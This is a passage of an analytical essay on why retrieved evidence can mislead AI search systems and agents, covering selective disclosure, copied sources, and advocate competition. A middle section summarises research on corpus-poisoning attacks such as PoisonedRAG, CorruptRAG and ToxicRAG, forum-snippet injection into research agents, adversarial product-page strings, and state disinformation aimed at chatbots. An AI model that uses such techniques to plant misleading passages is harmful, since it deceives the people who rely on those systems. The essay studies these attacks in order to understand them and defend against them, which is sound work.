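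The original prosecutor doesn't have this problem because he gains nothing from more evidence after either result. The judge already convicts after an incriminating result, and after an exonerating one she is certain that the defendant is innocent. Dai and colleagues prove, for a broad class of cases like these, that hidden studies can hurt the author only if the public study sometimes leaves the reader with a belief that the author could shift in his favor by disclosing selectively. The reader must also be uncertain how many extra studies the author can run. If the reader knows the number is three, for instance, the author can run three more, even uninformative ones, and publish them all to show that nothing is missing.

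The reader of a retrieved passage usually doesn't know how the study was designed or how many other studies the author ran. A sentence such as "in a clinical trial, the supplement lowered blood pressure" leaves out how often a useless supplement would have passed the same trial, and without that figure the reader can't calculate the likelihood ratio. A search agent can sometimes recover part of this information by looking up the trial's registered design and the company's other registered trials, but it can't do this for unregistered studies.

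## How do planted documents change answers, in experiments and on the open web?

An author who knows what people are likely to ask can write a page for one particular question, as well as choose which findings to report. A planted document is one that somebody puts into a corpus so that it will be retrieved for certain queries and change the answer. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, where researchers know which text is false. There are documented cases on the web, but no good measure of how common they are.

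### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that most later work builds on. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few short texts to the corpus. The attacker can't read the rest of the corpus or query the language model, and in the harder version of the test knows nothing about the retriever.

To change an answer, a planted text must rank among the top-k results for the target question and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one to make it resemble the question and one to support the false answer.

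The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions from three standard question sets, and the system read five passages per question. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The main result was a 90 percent success rate in a corpus of millions of texts. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

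| Question set | Passages in the corpus | Share planted for one question | Planted share of the top five | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.9 per million | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1.0 per million | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.6 per million | 89% | 91% | 92% |

Without the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered between 70 and 83 percent of the same questions correctly. The size of the corpus gave almost no protection. In a separate test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of questions.

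If every passage in the Natural Questions corpus except the five planted ones is accurate, a passage drawn at random is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, and the formula r/(1 − r) gives it a likelihood ratio of over 500,000. But about 96 percent of the passages the model is given for the targeted question are false. The accuracy of the corpus is therefore a very poor guide to the accuracy of what a search returns. The planted texts are designed to appear together in one prompt, which would hardly ever happen with five ordinary mistakes scattered among 2.7 million passages.

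An interested author would plant the same texts whether or not the claim was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

Planting also removes the advantage that obscure subjects have when authors write independently, because three competing pages are easier to outrank than a thousand.

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that only resembled the question took all five places but produced the false answer just 3 percent of the time. Texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to help the search find them, took 48 percent of the places and produced the false answer on 69 percent of questions. On HotpotQA, these texts took 99 percent of the places and produced the false answer every time, so someone planting a text doesn't always need to know how search systems work.

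Fact-checking systems that retrieve their evidence have the same weakness. *ADMIT* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 86 percent against such systems when planted text made up about 0.93 parts per million of the corpus.

### One document against the rest

Five planted texts can fill a prompt that holds five passages, so the model may never see the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, considered planting that many texts unrealistic and allowed the attacker only one per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses that text to cast doubt on the other passages by presenting the correct answer as out of date and the false one as newly confirmed.

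CorruptRAG succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions. The rate varied with the question set, the version of the attack and which of four models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, wrote the answer. In the same tests, a single PoisonedRAG text built without knowledge of the retriever succeeded on 52 to 83 percent of questions.

The planted passage competed with four others, but often not all four were relevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were truly relevant. Still, reliability weighting would favour two passages with the right answer over one false passage from an equally reliable source. A model that usually gives the planted passage's answer is not weighing sources this way. The planted text, which the attacker wrote, gives the model a reason to distrust the other passages.

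In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues turned the false update into a longer story. They had a language model invent events that supposedly overturned the accepted answer and institutions that supposedly endorsed the new one. They tested the attack on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Question set | CorruptRAG, four GPT models | ToxicRAG, four small models | Genuine passages in the ToxicRAG test |
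|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85–97% | 86–91% | 115–127 |
| HotpotQA | 84–98% | 74–80% | 200 |
| MS MARCO | 85–96% | 61–63% | 9,139 |

The success rates in the two columns can't be compared directly, because the models and document collections differed. When Lu, Li and colleagues ran the stronger version of CorruptRAG in their own setting, it succeeded on 55 to 77 percent of questions.

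The last column shows a more serious limitation. ToxicRAG's main tests searched only the passages linked to the chosen questions, plus 100 planted documents, which made up nearly half of the collection on Natural Questions. These results show that the story changes small models' answers once it is retrieved, but they are much weaker evidence that a search through millions of passages would find it. A further test on HotpotQA searched up to 100,000 passages, with one run at each collection size.

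Retrieval and persuasion came apart in these tests. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90 percent of questions when the texts were PoisonedRAG's, and for 47 percent when they were ToxicRAG's. Yet ToxicRAG changed about twice as many answers or more. (The count of top-ranked texts includes any written for a different question, so it overstates how often the right text came first.)

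### Realistic corpora and newer models

Korn (2026) provides the most useful check on these numbers in *Architecture Matters*. He ran the stronger CorruptRAG attack with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on the full corpus of 2.68 million passages. He used 921 questions for which an ordinary search already found correct evidence in its top ten results, so the model always had something to weigh against the planted text.

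Korn also planted an ordinary false passage, written in the style of an encyclopedia, with nothing added to help the search find it or to discredit other sources. It resembles an honest mistake or an outdated page more than an attack. The rates below cover only questions that each system had answered correctly before any passage was planted.

| System | CorruptRAG text | Ordinary false passage | Ordinary false passage, when retrieved |
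|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, one search | 81.9% | 30.7% | 49.3% |
| Agent that can search again | 43.8% | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| Recursive system, reading about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

A newer model and a realistic corpus made little difference to plain RAG, which still gave the attacker's answer four times out of five. The system's design mattered far more. The recursive system writes code to search and compare a large collection of passages. It may have done better because it reasoned differently or because the planted text was one among thousands of passages, but Korn's experiment can't separate these explanations.

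The ordinary false passage reached the top ten results for about 61.5 percent of questions, while the CorruptRAG text did so for nearly all of them. That explains only part of the difference in success, because even when the search found the ordinary passage, plain RAG adopted its answer about half the time, compared with 82 percent for the attack. Most of the attack's advantage came from how its text undermined the competing passages.

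An attack's success also depends on the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that no attack worked best on every model. Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Claude resisted much better than others. The subject of the corpus may matter too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested several datasets but did not measure how much the difficulty of detecting planted text varies by field.

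Published attacks work less well in real systems because these systems cut documents into chunks, which can split a planted text, and because users seldom type the exact question the attacker expected (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Confundo*). In their tests, even a slight rewording of the question could halve an attack's effectiveness. Zou and colleagues had found a smaller drop on Natural Questions, from 97 to 87 percent.

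These weaknesses are specific to particular attacks, and an attacker can work around them. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write texts that still work after being split into chunks and reworded. Under realistic conditions, these texts were up to 1.68 times as effective at changing factual answers as earlier attacks.

Some of the published success rates also depend on what counts as success. Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's words, even one that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. When they read GPT-4's answers themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent. Korn counted only answers that adopted the false claim and didn't give the correct one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best.

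Agents that search repeatedly are harder to mislead than plain RAG systems, but they are not safe. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 52 to 72 percent of questions against an early agent. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two public research agents and Google's Gemini Deep Research, counting only reports that endorsed a false conclusion. How often reports did so varied with the apparent authority of the source and how it presented the claim. Neither the document's rank in the search results nor adding more misleading documents after the first made much difference.

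In Xiao and Yu's experiments, moving a misleading document up the list greatly increased its influence. This seems to conflict with the result on rank, but their agents had only three tool calls and so could open very few documents. An agent with more tool calls is likely to reach the document wherever it ranks.

### Writing pages for AI search

Outside experiments, most people who want to influence an AI answer are probably selling something. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing web content so that AI search systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise it. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, which aims to move pages up ranked lists of links.

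Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in a 2024 study. According to *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that study found that edits such as adding quotations, statistics and citations could raise a page's visibility by up to 40 percent. Pages that initially ranked low gained the most. The study measured visibility by how much of the answer came from the page and how prominently the page appeared. It didn't measure whether answers became less accurate or whether readers changed their minds.

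Optimisation can weaken evidence even when every page is truthful. For example, a page asserting that the supplement works might have a likelihood ratio of 50 if a search draws it at random. If only sellers optimise, and this makes favourable pages 1.4 times as likely to come first, the formula for a biased retriever gives a ratio of 42. The factor of 1.4 is only a rough guide, because it treats a 40 percent gain in visibility as a 40 percent better chance of ranking first. If sceptical reviewers optimised just as effectively, the ratio would stay at 50.

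So honest optimisation does mild damage, and only when one side optimises more than the other. Other practices also called optimisation do more damage.

| Practice | What the supplement's maker does | What a sentence-by-sentence fact-check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimisation | Makes a complete and accurate page easier to find and quote | Nothing wrong |
| Selective promotion | Publishes and optimises only the favourable trials | Nothing wrong |
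| Falsehood | Invents a trial, a customer or an endorsement | The invention, if the checker can trace the claim |

The same edit can belong in any row. Adding a statistic raises a visibility score whether the number is real and representative, picked by the maker from twenty, or made up, but it helps readers only in the first case and misleads them in the other two.

Some manipulative text contains no information, true or false. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Lakkaraju, who used an algorithm to find a string of text that made a language model recommend a particular coffee machine. Adding the string to the product page of a machine the model had rarely recommended could make that machine the model's top choice.

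Researchers disagree about which edits work. Chen and colleagues also summarise a study by Wan and colleagues, who gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. Closer relevance to the query made the models much more likely to side with a page, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect. This seems to conflict with the finding that citations and statistics raise visibility, but the studies measured different outcomes. An answer can discuss a page at greater length without taking its side.

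In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran experiments comparing AI search with Google. The AI systems relied heavily on reviews and independent publications, which marketers call earned media, and much less on companies' own sites and social media. Independent reviewers have less reason to flatter a product, so favoring them seems sensible as long as they really are independent. But Chen and colleagues conclude that companies should aim to "dominate earned media". If companies follow this advice, more of their claims will reach AI systems through pages that look independent, and weighting pages by type of site will overstate how reliable those pages are.

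### A dozen words on a forum page

A company can publish on its own site and also on sites open to anyone, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where its words appear beside those of people with nothing to sell. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) investigated how much such pages influence research agents.

Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cryptocurrency, through three public agents. User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 percent of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The agents kept retrieving the same pages for different questions. One product comparison video appeared for 11 questions about the same topic.

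Because of this repetition, an attacker can find a page that keeps appearing and add to it. This solves the attacker's main problem, which is that an agent writes its own queries and nobody can predict them exactly.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated the attack without changing any live web pages. Whenever an agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet that search engines show under each result. In one example, 12 words about an invented restaurant led an agent to recommend it for Mexican food near Austin, alongside real restaurants.

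| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, if the page was returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column, the product of the other two, gives the overall effect of altering one page. The added words made up 0.1 to 3.1 percent of the text the agents retrieved. Altering three pages raised the overall rates to between 33 and 46 percent.

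The snippet test assumes that the search engine would display the added words, which an attacker can't guarantee. A second test avoided this assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads on three pages. The reports then mentioned the invention in 18 to 31 percent of runs. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the target pages came from the agents' own earlier searches. A real attacker would have to use a public search engine to guess which pages to target, and moderators might remove the comment.

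Results varied widely by topic. The agents readily accepted an invented roadside assistance company, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 percent of reports even when the search returned the altered page. For muscle-gain and weight-loss supplements, hardly any forum pages came up often enough to be worth altering.

Later tests showed that questions about supplements were also vulnerable. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum about medical supplements recognised that people were already trying such attacks there and changed the forum's rules. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then collected 460 questions from similar forums, mostly about substances with little good evidence behind them. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5 percent of runs, and 10 percent of all reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

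The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without putting false text on the real web, so they counted citations instead. In Gemini Deep Research, 12.1 percent of citations led to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research. The gap suggests that exposure differs widely between products that seem similar to users, although a low citation rate doesn't prove safety, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

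### Subjects on which nobody else has written

As a test, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a harmless lie online, that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how ChatGPT and Google came to repeat it in their answers. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had put one article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and cited a contest in South Dakota.

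Germain invented the subject of his page, so no one had written about it before. The page was therefore almost certain to reach the top results for anyone who asked about the subject, and no other passage contradicted it. The test shows that a system will repeat an unopposed claim from an obscure site, but not how the same system would handle one false page about blood pressure among thousands of other pages on the topic.

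Gizmodo reports that Google's AI now finds no technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating, and that ChatGPT no longer repeats the title. Reports about the hoax, such as the BBC's article, may have helped correct the answers by giving the systems something else to retrieve, but most false pages never get such coverage.

A false passage can also do harm when its author wasn't trying to influence an AI system. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke written before AI Overviews existed.

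The most disputed case involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's real audience seemed to be chatbots. Flooding the web with text so that language models will learn or retrieve it is called LLM grooming.

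In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues then ran a smaller audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), and found little evidence of grooming. They proposed instead that chatbots cite such sites when they meet a data void, a subject with little credible material available.

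*Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera opinion article on the audit, reports that 5 percent of answers contained false claims and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. These references clustered on questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered.

The rates of 33 and 5 percent don't contradict each other, because the audits measured different things. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to have spread. That is a sensible way to find out whether planted claims can get into answers, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one, since the claims weren't a sample of what users ask about.

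The two explanations are also compatible. Riddle, an outlet that covers Russia, argues that propaganda does best on obscure topics until they attract attention. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, writes that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Publishing on a topic nobody else has covered is the easiest way to meet the retrieval condition, as Germain's article demonstrated. A gap in coverage explains why the page reached the top results, whether or not its publisher looked for it.

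The network's intentions towards chatbots don't change how strong its pages are as evidence, but the dispute affects how to respond to those pages. Credible outlets could help by covering neglected stories if gaps in coverage are the main cause, but more coverage won't be enough if the network can displace good sources on well-covered subjects.

Neither audit could settle this, because neither compared answers to the same questions with and without the network's pages. It is also somewhat unclear how the false claims got into the answers. Alyukov and colleagues note in an appendix that every chatbot they tested could search the web and automatically determined when to do so. An answer without a citation might therefore reflect a page the chatbot had just retrieved or its training data.

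### The missing number

How often planted documents mislead people depends on three probabilities:

share of answers changed = chance that someone planted a text × chance that the search returns it × chance that the model adopts it.

The experiments estimate the second and third factors, sometimes well. They set the first to 1 because the researchers plant a text for every question. Nobody has measured the first factor on the open web. The supplement forum's moderators confirm that people try to plant text, and Germain had heard that people were using his trick all over the internet, but neither gives a rate. Counts of forum pages in search results measure the opportunity to plant text, not how many people take it.

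The figure matters even if it is small. Suppose there is a probability p that somebody has filled the top five with pages saying that the supplement works, regardless of whether it does. Otherwise the five passages come from independent sources with r = 0.8, as in the calculation that gave 1,024. The likelihood ratio of five favourable passages is then

[p + (1 − p) × 0.8⁵] / [p + (1 − p) × 0.2⁵].

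| Chance that someone filled the top five (p) | Likelihood ratio of five favourable passages | Probability that the supplement works, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 249 | 0.996 |
| 1% | 32 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 7.2 | 0.88 |

A one percent chance of planting reduces the ratio by about 97 percent. Five honest sources with r = 0.8 would all be wrong together only about three times in 10,000, so planting can be rare and still be the most likely explanation for five false passages that agree. If the planter can fill every place in the search results, the ratio never exceeds 1/p, however many favourable passages there are.

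An average value of p for the whole web would still be wrong for most questions, because the gain from spreading a false answer depends on the question. Few people gain from a false answer about the length of a river, but the supplement's maker gains from every reader who believes the supplement lowers blood pressure.

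## Does reading more sources correct the error?

A reader who suspects selection can retrieve fifty passages instead of five, or make sure the results cover both sides of a question. This may not help if the extra passages repeat what the reader already has or were selected by the same rule.

### Five pages, one report

If five web pages reprint one press release, four of them add nothing. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives an exact condition for this and borrows its name from the security term for fake identities controlled by one person. A further report Z adds nothing to the reports R that a reader already has if

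I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

which means that for someone who knows R, Z carries no information about the answer Θ. The number of websites or authors makes no difference. Five pages by the supplement's maker can be worth even less than one ordinary page, because the maker would have published them whether or not the supplement worked.

Sources often share only part of their error, like five journalists who summarise the same trial and each add mistakes of their own. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and a correlation of ρ between any two, k sources are worth

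k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. At ρ = 0.5, five sources are worth 1.67, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the loss for yes-or-no reports. In its model, a shared source is sometimes wrong, and each report usually repeats it correctly. When each report is right 65 percent of the time, three agreeing reports are worth 3 independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, and 1 if they are exact copies. Keeping one report per source, a common remedy, therefore discards evidence unless the other reports are exact copies. The table shows the same model's results for five favourable pages that are each right 80 percent of the time.

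| Correlation between errors | Likelihood ratio of five agreeing pages | Limit for any number of agreeing pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | None |
| 0.1 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the ratio of 1,024 by about 98 percent. More pages hardly help, because they only make the reader surer of what the shared source reported, and that source may be wrong. When twenty pages agree, the correct ratio is still 24.5, but a reader who treats them as independent gets about a trillion.

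*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* measured this overconfidence with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent. When the calculation treated the agent's reports as independent, its intervals contained the true value 94.0 percent of the time with one report, but only 26.3 percent of the time with 32 reports of the same origin. The drop disappeared when the reports had independent origins. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for 32 copies of one report. Treating them as independent shrinks a 95 percent interval by a factor of √32, and the smaller interval contains the true value about 27 percent of the time. The agent's misreadings of a document were also strongly correlated, at about 0.72, so having the same model reread a page is a poor check.

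Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles. They classified 150 of the matched pairs with an AI assistant's help. Of these, 52 were wire stories, 40 were articles shared by papers with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated content. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login pages.

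Comparing the wording of articles doesn't reliably find dependent ones. The detector caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether an article added any new names, recognised most machine rewrites but only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from the same source. Neither method can detect outlets that agree on a false story without copying one another.

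### More pages from the same search

Reading further down a biased ranking can also increase confidence in a false claim, even when every page is independent. Suppose again that half of the pages on a subject assert claim A if it is true, and one in a hundred do if it is false. There are a thousand pages, and the search lists the pages that assert A first. If A is false, about ten pages assert it. A selection-naive reader who starts at even odds would calculate the following:

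| Passages read | Asserting A | Not asserting A | Odds for A, ignoring selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 312 million to 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 105 trillion to 1 |
| 68 | 10 | 58 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | Overwhelmingly against |

Reading twenty passages instead of five makes the reader more confident in the wrong conclusion. It has to read 68 before it begins to favor the correct one. A reader who knew how the search ranked pages would be practically certain that A was false as soon as it saw that the eleventh passage did not assert A, because about 500 pages would have supported A if it were true.

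Real rankings are less strict, so the odds would usually change direction sooner. But few systems read enough pages to run out of favourable ones, and even reading the whole corpus wouldn't recover trials that their sponsors never published.

### Advocates on opposite sides

Reading more sources is more likely to help if the extra ones come from people who want the reader to believe the opposite. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed this idea for parties who provide verifiable information. A sophisticated reader who knows what facts could exist and what each party wants may need only one party, because it can draw the right conclusion from what that party leaves out. For a reader without that knowledge, several parties aren't always enough. For example, three companies selling the same supplement may all leave out the same failed trial.

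The result is better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Even a reader who doesn't recognise the parties' motives then reaches the decision it would make with all the facts, according to the summary in *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001). The intuition is that any other decision is worse for one of the parties, who can change it by producing the missing facts. That party must have the facts and be able to show them to the reader.

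Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, extended the result to a selection-naive jury that also starts out biased. Botelho describes their model as a series of coin flips. The jury wants to know the coin's chance of landing heads. Each side pays for its own flips, and the plaintiff reports heads while the defendant reports tails. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury reaches the right answer as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

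A short calculation shows why. Let h and t be the numbers of heads and tails reported, so that an unbiased jury's estimate is h/(h + t). Suppose the plaintiff receives an award equal to this estimate, the defendant pays it, and each flip costs c. Finding one head costs the plaintiff c/p on average, and finding one tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). Each side stops when another result would cost more than it gains:

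t/(h + t)² = c/p

h/(h + t)² = c/(1 − p).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives h/t = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate equals p. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.001, the plaintiff reports 32 heads and the defendant 128 tails. If the jury starts as if it had already seen 20 heads, the plaintiff reports only 12, and the estimate is still 0.2. If it starts with 40 heads, the plaintiff has no reason to report any, and the estimate rises to 0.22.

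The correction depends on how the bias works. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino studied a bias that multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it, and found that competition doesn't remove it. In the example, a jury that counts every head twice would estimate p at 1/3. A language model that gives extra weight to one style of page has the same kind of bias. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, also point out that strong prior beliefs affect which cases reach court.

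Competition also works less well when the sides have unequal stakes. If the plaintiff has ten times as much to gain as the defendant has to lose, the same equations put the jury's estimate at 0.71 instead of 0.2. This is a serious problem in the supplement case, because the maker profits from every buyer it persuades, while a reviewer with nothing to sell gains little from proving that the supplement doesn't work. Rival manufacturers may not help either, if they sell similar supplements.

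Advocates can also compete over how to interpret evidence that everyone can see. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) found that if a court can't tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely, its decisions favour the side whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. This bias shrinks as evidence accumulates or the court gets better at telling interpretations apart.

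### Places that stay empty

A search system can determine how much space each side gets, though it can't force anyone to publish. Cao and Sun's *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* shows that what happens to unused space can matter more than how the space is divided.

In their model, two advocates have real findings and can withhold any of them. One wants a high estimate, the other a low one, and a selection-naive reader averages the findings it sees. Suppose each advocate has 100 studies, and each study gives a value of 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 otherwise. The true average is 5. If each advocate chooses the studies for half of the display, one shows only 9s, the other only 4s, and the reader's average is 6.5.

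Now suppose every study gets a place of the same size, which stays empty if its owner withholds the result. The first advocate fills about 20 places with studies that have a value of 9, and the second fills about 80 with studies that have a value of 4. The reader's average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5. It is closer to 4 because the second advocate had more favourable findings to show, although both had equal opportunities.

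With more than two possible values, an advocate has to determine which findings are favourable. A finding raises the reader's average if it is above the current average and lowers it if it is below, so both advocates use the average itself, c, as their dividing line. In the example, their efforts balance when

½ × ⅕ × (9 − c) = ½ × ⅘ × (c − 4),

which gives c = 5. Cao and Sun prove that if the advocates know each other's findings, every equilibrium gives the same average. When both have many studies from the same distribution, equal exposure makes that average correct, because deviations above and below a mean always balance. This holds even if the distribution is very lopsided.

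If advocates can shift unused exposure to their best findings, the reader's estimate stays the same whatever the truth is, as the example shows when we change the share of 9s.

| Share of studies with a value of 9 | True average | Estimate if unused places stay empty | Estimate if advocates can transfer exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.05 | 4.05 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
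| 80% | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

In general, when the range of possible findings is fixed, the estimate under full transfer depends only on the ends of that range and on how the exposure is divided. A reader who ignored the evidence could do at least as well. Partial transfer does less damage. In the original example, the estimate is 6 if each advocate reassigns half of its unused exposure.

The result for equal exposure has limits. If one advocate's favourable findings tend to be further from the truth than the other's, that advocate should get less than half the exposure, and the right share may depend on the answer the reader is trying to find. The estimate is also noisier than with full disclosure, and in the example its variance is 36 percent higher. The rules must stop advocates from inventing findings, splitting one study into several entries or substituting another study for the one they registered.

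Cao and Sun describe a panel that lists studies before their results are known, but the distinction also applies to search. The top-k places behave like transferable exposure, because a search for five passages returns five. When a company withholds a failed trial, another page takes its place, quite possibly one of the company's own. Reserving half of the places for each side doesn't solve this, since each side can still fill its half with its best material. It would be closer to the rule that works to give every registered trial a place and leave that place blank if no result has appeared.

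### Equal numbers for each side

Presenting both sides equally can mislead readers even when no advocate is involved. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) simulates readers who learn about the world from journalists but ignore how events are selected for reporting. Under a fairness rule, journalists report equal numbers of events above and below a neutral point, defined as what society considers unremarkable. Under an extremity rule, they report only events that are far enough from that point.

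Suppose that studies of the supplement vary around a true effect of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the neutral point is no effect. About 84 percent of the studies then find a benefit. Selection can distort the average even when every reported result is real. A reader who sees equal numbers of results above and below zero gets an average of about 0.38, because negative results make up about three times their true share. A reader who sees only results above 1 or below −1 gets an average of about 1.66.

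More reports wouldn't fix these errors. Each simulated reader saw 1,000 reports, and without confirmation bias its beliefs generally settled close to the distribution the journalists reported.

The fairness rule did reduce errors on average when journalists also exaggerated or favoured extremes, because it pulled estimates back towards the neutral point. The rule did harm when readers tended to ignore reports far from their current beliefs. These readers often settled near one of two clusters of results, so people who saw the same coverage could become polarised. Mohseni and colleagues still expect fairness to help against partisan outlets that report only one side.

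The neutral point may come from a public misconception. If most people wrongly think a question is evenly balanced, coverage that gives each side equal space will seem fair to them and help the misconception persist.

A system that searches for a claim and its opposite, then keeps three passages for each, follows much the same rule. It will usually find three for each side whichever is right, so the count has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The search can still show a reader the best arguments on both sides, but the reader has to judge them by content and find out separately how much evidence each side has. Cao and Sun's equal exposure avoids this problem because an advocate with few favourable findings can't fill all its places.

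### Which extra source to read

The most useful extra source is usually one whose errors have a different cause. In the model of shared sources above, with a correlation of 0.3 and r = 0.8, agreeing pages from one group have a ratio of at most 9.4, however many there are. Two agreeing pages from unrelated groups have a ratio of 16, and five have a ratio of 71 if two come from one group and three from another. A search system could look for such sources by choosing evidence from different trials, laboratories and funders. This is harder than choosing from different websites, but it is a much better way to find sources whose errors have different causes.

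The same applies to systems that send out several agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if three agents share a model family, a retrieval corpus or a tool, their three messages may contain much less independent information than they appear to. Giving one of the agents a trial register to search could therefore help more than adding a fourth agent with the same search engine.

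A claim gains especially strong support when a source with opposing interests agrees with it. If a company that sells a competing blood-pressure treatment concedes that the supplement works, that concession deserves more weight than another page from the maker, because the competitor had a reason to keep quiet. The model can give the concession this extra weight only if it has information about who wrote the page and what they sell.

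## Do language models discount interested and dependent sources?

A language model may not use information about who wrote a page and what they sell, even when the prompt includes it. Vigilance is cognitive scientists' term for adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. Several groups have tested language models for vigilance and for the related skill of noticing when two reports share an origin.

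### Motives in vignettes and in real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared ten models with a rational model of advice from people who may have a stake in it. In that model, the speaker weighs the listener's reward against her own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward.

The speaker's benevolence, λ, ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). She usually says whatever leads to the higher joint reward, and the listener reasons backwards from what she said.

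Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that buying a product is worth 1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and that the speaker earns a commission, in the same units, if the listener buys. With a moderately consistent speaker (β = 4 in the model's notation), her recommendation has these likelihood ratios:

| Speaker's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 3 |
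|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 25 | 12 |

A selfish speaker's recommendation is uninformative at any commission, as with cheap talk. When the commission is large, a recommendation from someone who cares equally about both sides is also uninformative, but a close friend's advice keeps much of its value as evidence.

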